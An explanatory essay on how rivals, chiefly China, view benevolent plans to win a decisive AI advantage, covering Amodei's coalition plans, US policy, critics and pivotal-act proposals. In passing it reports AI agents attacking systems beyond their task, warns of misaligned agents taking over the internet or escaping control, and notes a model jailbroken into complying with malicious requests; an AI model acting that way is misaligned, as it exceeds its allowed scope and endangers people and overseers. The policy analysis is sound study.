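# How Rivals Perceive Benevolent Plans to Secure a Decisive AI Advantage

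## What a decisive AI advantage would be, and why rivals' views of it matter

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals combined, whatever they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into debates about artificial intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than people could dictate the future. Much of the discussion since has treated that prospect as a danger, but some people see it as an opportunity if the right party gets there first. They variously favor a coalition of democracies, a single nation, or the makers of an aligned AI, meaning a system that reliably pursues the goals its makers or users intend. They promise that the leader will use its power for everyone's good, including that of rivals who could no longer resist.

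Rivals may not believe the promise, and they will act on what they do believe while they still can. In 1946, for example, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all nuclear technology under an international body tied to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, says this was because the communist states would have been outvoted. An American could honestly see the plan as giving up a monopoly, while Moscow saw a body that its opponents would run. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

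### A lead, a decisive advantage and a permanent one

Grace summarizes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on circumstances, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Several states can already devastate any country on earth without being able to govern it. The entry notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler may also have to be safe from attack, now and later.

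People often run together three situations that a rival has good reason to keep apart.

A developer has a *lead* when its best model can do today what a rival's will be able to do in some months. Such leads are ordinary. In Bostrom's historical examples, the front-runner was ahead by a few months to a few years.

A *decisive advantage* is a matter of power, and no fixed lead in months guarantees it. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers an American project that builds superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field) one week before a Chinese one. The effect depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and if China's stay nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its standing. Delaney also separates winning from winning without heavy losses. A country with a decisive advantage could be almost sure of getting its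 way and still lose trade, resources or even cities in the process. It would need what Delaney calls an "overwhelming" advantage to make its losses negligible. Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many separate parties controlled the copies. Several competing companies hold the American lead in 2026, and Washington would have to direct them before it could use that lead.

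A *permanent advantage* is a decisive one that nobody can later undo. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world, strong enough to solve its major coordination problems. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 shows why a decisive advantage should not be assumed to be permanent. One member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, and would have survived the bombing too. A third doubted that the United States could have stayed dominant even if it had succeeded.

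A singleton could avoid tyranny by enforcing only a few rules, for example against catastrophic weapons, and otherwise leaving people alone. This is roughly what the benevolent planners have in mind. For the rival, though, the worst feature is permanence. A country that loses for a decade can recover and punish the winner for broken promises, but if the loss is permanent, it has to rely on promises the winner will be free to break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

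### How months might turn into dominance

The usual argument relies on AI that does AI research. Suppose a rival follows exactly the leader's path, six months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, the leader's models can complete tasks nearly three times as long as the rival's. Now suppose the leader's models take over the research and the doubling time drops to one month. Six months later, the leader's models can complete tasks 64 times as long as the rival's, although the rival is still only six months behind. The rival would get the same acceleration six months after the leader, but Delaney expects a leader that far ahead to use the interval to interfere with the rival's AI projects and to build first an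 economic and industrial lead and eventually a military one.

The numbers in that example are illustrative, and there are at least four reasons to doubt that the real process would go so far.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, argued that technology spreads because its owner usually earns most by selling or leasing it widely. Christiano also argued that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong argument against a single laboratory gaining a decisive advantage, but a much weaker one against a large state or an alliance doing so, since either would start with a sizeable share of the world's output and need a far smaller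 increase in productivity. Christiano acknowledged that technologies sometimes stay within one country or coalition in wartime.

Rivals can also steal a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Delaney reckons that if spies can still copy that file late in the process, a large gap may never open. But a stolen model still needs compute, the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts US compute at roughly seven times China's. With that much more compute, a country can run many more copies of the same model, and run them faster.

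Physical requirements also slow some routes to dominance more than others. Even a very well-designed missile defence needs factories, materials, test ranges and trained crews, while cyberweapons are software and don't have to be manufactured. Christiano expected AI to be better suited to productive work than to war, partly because war demands so much equipment and personnel.

Nuclear weapons are perhaps the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. To escape retaliation, a leader would have to disable a rival's whole arsenal before the rival noticed. Delaney thinks this would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. Command systems can be cut off from outside networks, and swarms of miniature drones sent to attack the launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. Those would be enough to deter an invasion, but it is less clear that they would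 protect a country from being outgrown, outbid and made irrelevant over twenty years.

These doubts make a decisive advantage uncertain without making it safe to ignore. A government does not need to think the event likely in order to fear it, when the loss would be total and irreversible. (How many people in Beijing think it possible at all is a separate and contested matter.)

### Where the competition stands in late 2026

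Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Most estimates of the American lead measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Outsiders can easily test the leading Chinese models because most are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made this comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and again in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, AISI, made a similar comparison for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newest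 figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026).

| Date (2026) | Source | What the estimate compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | about 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
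| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Freedom Frequency | leading laboratories in general | 6 to 9 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |

The public gap is between three and nine months, and much of that range comes from the choice of test. For example, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular composite of benchmarks. Only one American model was ahead of it, at 58. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version that gives more weight to real software engineering and scientific work. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur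 Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports that by early December the same model ranked twelfth with 47, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Newer American releases account for some of the fall. Qi thinks the revised test is fairer, and suspects that American laboratories have begun to pull away because their AI is now improving itself.

Readers who prefer a different estimate of the gap can find one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage difference in benchmark scores is hard to translate into months of lead time, let alone into power.

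If the leader is moving faster than its rival, the rival will need longer to catch up than a backward-looking gap suggests. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but estimated that the leading Chinese laboratories would need nearly nine months from the April launch of Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, to match it. Every estimate also rests on models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Beijing therefore has to guess at the lead inside the laboratories, which is the lead that would matter most to it.

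These figures show a lead but not a decisive advantage. The leading country has much more compute, and serious people on both sides think leads may start to compound.

### What a rival would want to know

Two states can frighten each other even if neither wishes the other harm. When one takes a step for its own safety, the other is left more exposed and cannot be sure of the motive, so it responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart, because an attacker needs the same understanding of software that goes into repairing a flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for about $1,000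 each, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before they reached users.

American policy has already followed this pattern. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, along with the belief that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly. On this view, whoever built it first would dominate for good, so the United States had to slow China down. It did so mainly with export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic quoted in the article, calls the race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because acting on it could make it true. In the summer of 2025, the White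 House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". The article reports that at a meeting in Shanghai just afterwards, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for the people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

A benevolent plan is meant to differ from a bid for dominance. To decide whether it does, a rival must settle three questions, and a good answer to one does little to settle the others.

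The rival cannot tell from the leader's assurances whether the leader is sincere, because an insincere leader would give the same ones. It will look at the leader's conduct instead. Delaney expects China to distrust American assurances because the United States has at times sought to overthrow governments that it saw as challenging its core interests.

A rival could be certain that the present leader is honest and still not know whether the leader will keep its promises later, or who will hold power in fifteen years. Governments and company boards change. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, according to Transformer, and that was an ordinary reversal made with courts, allies and voters all in place. Once the leader had a decisive advantage, the outside pressures that normally hold a state to its word would no longer apply.

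A rival might find the outcome unacceptable even if everyone kept the promise, because the rival and the planner may want different things. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. A leader could bring about both while making every Chinese citizen rich and safe, exactly as promised. The people now governing China would consider that a defeat, even though the planner would consider it a success. The leader's AI might also escape its makers' control, which would harm the rival along with everyone else, however kind the intentions were.

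## Plans for a democratic coalition or a single nation to hold the lead

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an optimistic essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of it concerns what AI could do for medicine and poverty, but a few paragraphs on peace and government contain the best-known coalition plan. Amodei saw nothing in the technology itself that would favor democracy, and concluded that democracies would have to get ahead and use their lead deliberately. He called this the "entente strategy". It goes roughly like this:

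1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
2. The coalition turns its advantage into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to a growing circle of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
4. Its adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to take the same bargain than to go on competing with a stronger opponent.

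A government that took the bargain would get the cures and the economic growth, but it might not stay in office. Amodei hoped that democracies would use their better AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, gradually making the world more democratic. He described the best outcome as an "eternal 1991". Americans remember 1991 as the year they won the Cold War, but the Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet Union's breakup that year as a warning ever since.

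Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a more US-centred version that June. In *Situational Awareness*, the United States government takes charge of the leading laboratories' work by about 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project. Before then, the laboratories must protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and companies must build the largest data centres in the United States or allied countries. Close allies help to develop superintelligence, and a wider group of countries shares the civilian benefits. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years could give as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War.

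Aschenbrenner was more explicit than Amodei about what the loser would get. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of the technology. On paper, this would leave the Communist Party in power, which Amodei's plan does not promise. In both plans, though, the rival gets its best offer when it has little power left to resist a bad one. Aschenbrenner relies on this, expecting China to negotiate because it would know it could not win.

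### How the coalition plan developed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. One of his five worries was that an existing power might use this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to dominate everyone else. He most feared the Chinese Communist Party doing so, and thought that refusing to sell it chips was the simplest defence. But he warned that democratic governments and AI companies could abuse the same power, and called for firm limits on what a democracy may do with AI to its own people.

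Those limits protect the leader's citizens, but not necessarily a rival. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that nothing could justify using them against Americans. He accepts that the same weapons may be necessary against foreign adversaries.

The June essay also contains the fullest design for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules and spread the economic gains. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit others that met its standards, making it steadily more attractive to join and less attractive to stay outside. Ideally, every country would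 eventually join. Any that did not would face a coalition well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

China could therefore join in principle. But a member must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants in the United States, where courts or a legal panel might have the power to switch off autonomous weapons. The Communist Party would have to accept limits on its rule that it has refused for decades. A small autocracy with no prospect of building frontier AI might decide that the benefits justify such limits. The Party would probably see them as a demand for surrender, even if it were offered very good medicines in return.

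Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts the lead the coalition needs at 12 to 24 months and describes two futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and restricts the sale of chipmaking tools. It also acts against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one, which Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It promotes American AI abroad, partly to deny Chinese companies a foothold. By 2028 the United States has that lead and is extending it, and Chinese companies sell little outside a small group of autocracies. In the second future, the United States fails to act, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

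The paper has reasons for thinking the first future achievable. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. With tighter controls, the United States might have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. (Dan Wang's estimate of the present ratio was seven.)

Anthropic offers rivals much less than the 2024 essays did. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says that its quarrel is with the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, but it promises no share of the benefits to a China that stays as it is. It also says that talks are most likely to be productive "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". That makes sense for the US, which could then ask for more, but China would be negotiating when it has the least to bargain with and the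 US would have the least need to keep an agreement.

The same paper rejects the word "race" because this contest will have no finish line. But it also describes the American lead as self-reinforcing, because better AI attracts allies, whose markets and talent then produce better AI. In the June essay, Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If that comparison is even roughly right, a two-year lead that keeps growing could become a decisive strategic advantage without anyone announcing it.

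### Slowing down without giving up the lead

By September Amodei had become convinced that the companies were moving too fast. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

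Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over Chinese projects, because slowing any further would let China pull ahead. In his essay, Amodei therefore also called for a ban on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese use of foreign data centres over the internet.

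The plan pairs the slowdown with the chip controls because a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work. American companies that are six months ahead can take up to six months for extra caution without falling behind. If export controls add another six months, they can take up to a year. This is a sensible way to get people who fear China to support caution, but it means that the more careful the leader wants to be, the further behind it needs the rival to stay. Beijing still has some reason to prefer this plan to the one from May. A slower leader is less likely to lose control of its AI, a loss that would harm China too, and the third step gives China a role other than falling behind.

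In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) kept the condition, restating the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### Official calls to win

The American government's own plan is blunter. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, and the export of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. Under the plan, officials would counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set technical standards and enforce chip controls more strictly. Allies that sell China what the United States withholds could face tariffs and other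 penalties. The plan makes no provision for an agreement with China, even if China wanted one.

President Donald Trump has said little to fill the gap. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He allowed that some guardrails might be possible, but suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Nine days later he declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed global leader (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

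Trump offers a rival almost nothing compared with Amodei, but he also asks for less. He does not make China's political system a condition of anything, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which were well above the previous limit, to approved Chinese customers. Amodei's plans would forbid such sales. Although Trump wants to win, some officials in Beijing may well find him easier to deal with than a company that promises to cure their diseases but wants to deny them chips.

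### Many voices, and no way to tell which is the policy

An official in Beijing following American news that September would have struggled to tell what the United States intended. Within nine hours of Amodei's call to slow down, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed it. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thought the messages looked almost coordinated and reflected commercial and political interests as well as real concern about safety. The next day, the president dismissed such warnings as the work of unnamed "negative forces". Later that month he received Xi Jinping, China's leader, at the White House, and his administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as too divided to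 act.

Each kind of statement is hard to interpret for a different reason. A law binds people, but bills can sit in Congress for years. A president is in charge but may say something different next week. A chief executive's essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but its author builds the technology and has the attention of legislators. When China's commerce ministry cited Amodei's September essay as proof of American intentions, Stan objected that the ministry was treating a personal blog post as White House policy. That criticism is fair, but the distinction is not so clear, because a proposal in an essay can become law a year later. Testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said the Biden administration had not done enough to extend America's lead and urged the committee to concentrate on access to advanced chips. The November essay backs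 three bills on chip controls, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Statements from one company can also seem to conflict. In February 2025, in a statement on the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic wrote that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish global military dominance. Four months earlier, its chief executive had recommended that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. The two statements are consistent if one trusts democracies, but not autocracies, with such superiority. A rival does not share that view and will read the statements together.

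A cautious government would probably give the most weight to the most threatening statements, because missing a real threat would harm it more than overreacting to an empty one. Better wording also could not make the kinder statements fully reassuring, because they come from people who do not command the American government, and its leaders have promised very little. Even if Beijing were sure that Amodei meant what he said about sharing the benefits, it would still not know who would deliver them.

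### The case for a democratic lead

The planners may still be right to want the lead. Their strongest argument concerns people who live under the rival's rule. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of police, censors and soldiers, some of whom might refuse an order. AI could do much of this work without them, and Anthropic fears repression on a scale that human enforcers could never achieve. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. If AI made such a system permanent, its victims could never overthrow it. Many people in China might therefore feel rescued by an outcome that the Party would consider a defeat.

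But a lead alone does not prevent this. In Anthropic's own favorable scenario, China gets AI comparable to America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030, and could then automate its police. The lead would protect people in Xinjiang only if whoever held it used it to do more, such as press China to reform or keep China behind indefinitely. Those uses would alarm Beijing most, and the paper does not explain how either would work.

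The military argument has a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. This seems right, but a Chinese planner could make the same argument about American laboratories, since one of them did build such a model first.

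Planners also fear a close race. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said that opposing a race is consistent with supporting export controls, because he worries about the United States and China being evenly matched. Two laboratories a few weeks apart will each be tempted to skip a safety test that a laboratory with a year's lead would have time to run. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

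The argument is sound but incomplete, because American companies are also racing each other. A two-year lead over China would not slow a company whose nearest competitor is across San Francisco. The second step of Amodei's September plan is meant to address this. Without that step, the companies could use the whole lead to get ahead of one another, and China would have given up its position for no gain in safety.

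Finally, the planners say that there is no enforceable alternative, because the authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution than Amodei, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On this view, holding the lead makes it possible to be careful.

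### What the critics say

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei within weeks of the original essay, in a piece calling the plan "the AGI entente delusion" (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most things people can do). He argued that an entente only makes sense if the coalition can control what it builds, and he thought nobody was on course to learn how in time. He expected the strategy to make things worse by pushing China to race as well, so that both sides cut corners. He called the contest a suicide race, in which everyone loses as soon as anyone reaches the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He recommended that each country, out of self-interest, limit its own companies to powerful but controllable tools.

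Amodei's answer is that people can build AI safely if they take enough care. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Events have still moved him somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. In his September essay, he warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating it as a weapon that obeys whichever state owns it when he writes about China. The two fears are compatible, since a technology can be dangerous whether or not it obeys. But the plan depends on the leader's own AI obeying, and Amodei's reasons for slowing down are also reasons to doubt that it will.

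Other critics doubt that a lead would be worth so much. One is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI and has criticized the company's outlook in an essay, *Anthropic's Dogma*. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding finds that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies such as machine tools and electricity through their whole economies, which took decades and depended on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Being first to invent them mattered much less. If AI is like that, a model that is 12 months better does not give its owner a commanding position, and the United States is provoking China for an advantage it would not get. Bauschard similarly asks what the lead would be in, since America could have the better model while China has more AI in its factories.

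Anthropic partly agrees. Its May paper lists adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts in the competition and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, but it still ranks model quality first. The main question dividing the two sides is whether AI will do AI research. No earlier technology could design its successor, so if AI can, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to AI. If it can't, or if progress soon depends on factories and experiments again, Ding's history is a better guide than Amodei's example of the swordsmen. Evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up its own development favors Amodei here, though it does not show how large the effect will become.

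A third group objects to the plan's effect on the rival. The Current Affairs essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises the security dilemma. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because China is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, which is part of why he thinks Anthropic must help the United States. An official in Beijing who fears American power can reason the same way and conclude that China must lead. Each side then sees the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022, justified by advantages that nobody had specified.

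The planners can reply that a security dilemma requires both sides to want only safety, and that if Beijing wants dominance anyway, American restraint would help it. Anthropic notes that China began its big programmes to build its own chip industry years before the export controls, so the controls cannot have caused them. But this doesn't establish China's motive, because a state planning to dominate would want its own chips, and so would a state that was afraid of being cut off. Outsiders cannot easily tell from Chinese chip factories which kind of state China is, and Chinese observers of American data centres have the same difficulty. Amodei's plan, like any plan for a large lead, could also give China a reason to act early, because, as Bauschard points out, China could think its chance to act was running out.

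Some critics would prefer that no country or coalition lead. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group of states cannot govern dangers that reach everyone. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever bloc their government belonged to, and so would a loss of control over AI. The institute favors a process under the United Nations. Amodei could reply that a small group can act sooner, and that he wants everyone to join eventually. But a country has more reason to trust rules it helped write than rules it is invited to sign later.

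*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most direct challenge to the claim that nothing else is enforceable. It contains a complete draft treaty that would stop all countries from developing superintelligence until they could do so safely, and would rely on verification rather than trust. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Amodei thinks such a halt is infeasible, and he may be right that governments would not agree to one. The difficulty of verification is a weaker reason to reject it, because his own third step also depends on verification. To check that China was keeping to a speed limit, inspectors would need to know where its advanced chips were and what its largest data centres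 were doing, which is most of what they would need to know to enforce a halt.

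## Proposals for an aligned AI to take one decisive action

A coalition would have to keep its lead for years, through changes of government. Some AI safety researchers have discussed a much quicker plan, which they call a pivotal act, in which the first group to build a powerful aligned AI uses it once to permanently prevent others from building a dangerous one. A single laboratory could attempt this without asking any government, including its own.

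Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. Since late 2021, researchers have used the term for good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds. Curing cancer would not count, because people would go on building more powerful AI as before. Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive might count, and so might copying human researchers into computers and running them fast enough to solve alignment in time. But most arguments about pivotal acts concern a more aggressive example, stopping every other project that might produce a hostile superintelligence.

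### Why the first group would have to stop the rest

The best-known version of the reasoning is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Because AI chips (GPUs) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be too. A careful group cannot protect anyone just by making its own AI safe, because a careless one will catch up months later. Even if all the powerful groups held back, weaker ones would eventually gain the same ability unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. He concludes that the careful group must use its AI to stop the others while it still has few competitors.

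Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines find and destroy every AI chip on earth. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it would be needlessly hard to do safely. He uses it as a stand-in because every real candidate he knows of is too far outside acceptable politics to discuss, and because it slightly overstates the power needed. He also uses it to test alignment methods, by asking whether a method could control an AI strong enough to do this. He thinks most couldn't. He also thinks no weak, safe act would be enough, because if stopping everyone were easy, people could do it now without AI.

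If machines actually burned all GPUs, the United States would lose more than China, because it has several times as much compute. But whoever controlled those machines would have a power that nobody else had. A foreign government would also be little reassured to hear that the example is only a stand-in, because its author believes that something nearly as drastic is necessary and would rather not name it.

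The planner and the rival may also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI that did the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He believes the alternative is the near-certain death of everyone, which would make this reasonable. A government that thinks the danger much smaller would see a foreign laboratory gambling with its citizens' lives. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. This would compensate her but give her no say. They also suggest that it may be worth favoring paths that give someone a decisive strategic advantage, in case the world needs stabilizing.

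### Critch's objection to the intention itself

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published two months before *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) answered a version of the argument that he had heard from dozens of people. He agreed that unaligned AI could cause extinction and that someone would probably build it if the world let every project continue, but he rejected the conclusion that the first laboratory with a safe AI should shut down the others by force. He argued that well before that point, the laboratory would probably have developed surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who could then help to regulate the technology.

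He also argued, more originally, that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A laboratory that intends to hack its competitors, destroy their hardware or threaten them has to hire people who can tolerate that. Other institutions will not want to work with it. Its own employees will start to suspect each other of disloyalty, and some will leave for competitors, taking their knowledge of the plan with them. The competitors will fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the laboratory gets a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use the AI quickly, before anyone can shut it down or prepare a defence.

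Critch was writing about companies, but the argument is stronger between states. An American company that fears another can go to court. A raid on a data centre in China would be an attack on Chinese territory, and Beijing would probably hold Washington responsible even if the laboratory had acted alone.

Critch does want someone to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. One of the emergencies he describes is an irresponsible nation developing AI unsafely. He doesn't say who would decide which nations are irresponsible, and China and the United States would each name the other.

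### Secrecy, gentler acts and the lack of alternatives

Several people who replied to Critch thought he had missed the main reason for considering such acts. One pointed out that advocates of these acts imagine a world in which most organizations don't care about the danger, and that saying this is the United Nations' job doesn't help them if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. Another suspected that advocates would concede that their plan was unlikely to work but would consider regulation even less likely to work.

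This is the best reply, and its strength depends on politics. It was stronger in 2022 than in September 2026, when the heads of several AI labs endorsed a slowdown, though the president did not.

A laboratory could also try to avoid frightening anyone by keeping its intention secret, but Critch's point about departing staff suggests that the secret would not last. Even without a leak, a foreign intelligence agency can read *AGI Ruin* and work out that a laboratory persuaded by it would have a motive both to strike first and to deny planning to. The agency then has no reason to trust denials, even from laboratories that sincerely reject the idea. Critch wrote that the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold this view. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favored invasive acts and more who joked about them, and he worried that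 outsiders could not tell the difference.

The remaining reply is to choose a gentler act. One of Arbital's candidates is an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. One of Critch's commenters went further and suggested that the leading project leave its competitors alone. It could use its AI to make people harder to harm, for instance with new vaccines, and shut down only those AIs that attacked. The commenter admitted that a less careful project might overtake the leading project, and Yudkowsky thinks such measures are too weak for that reason.

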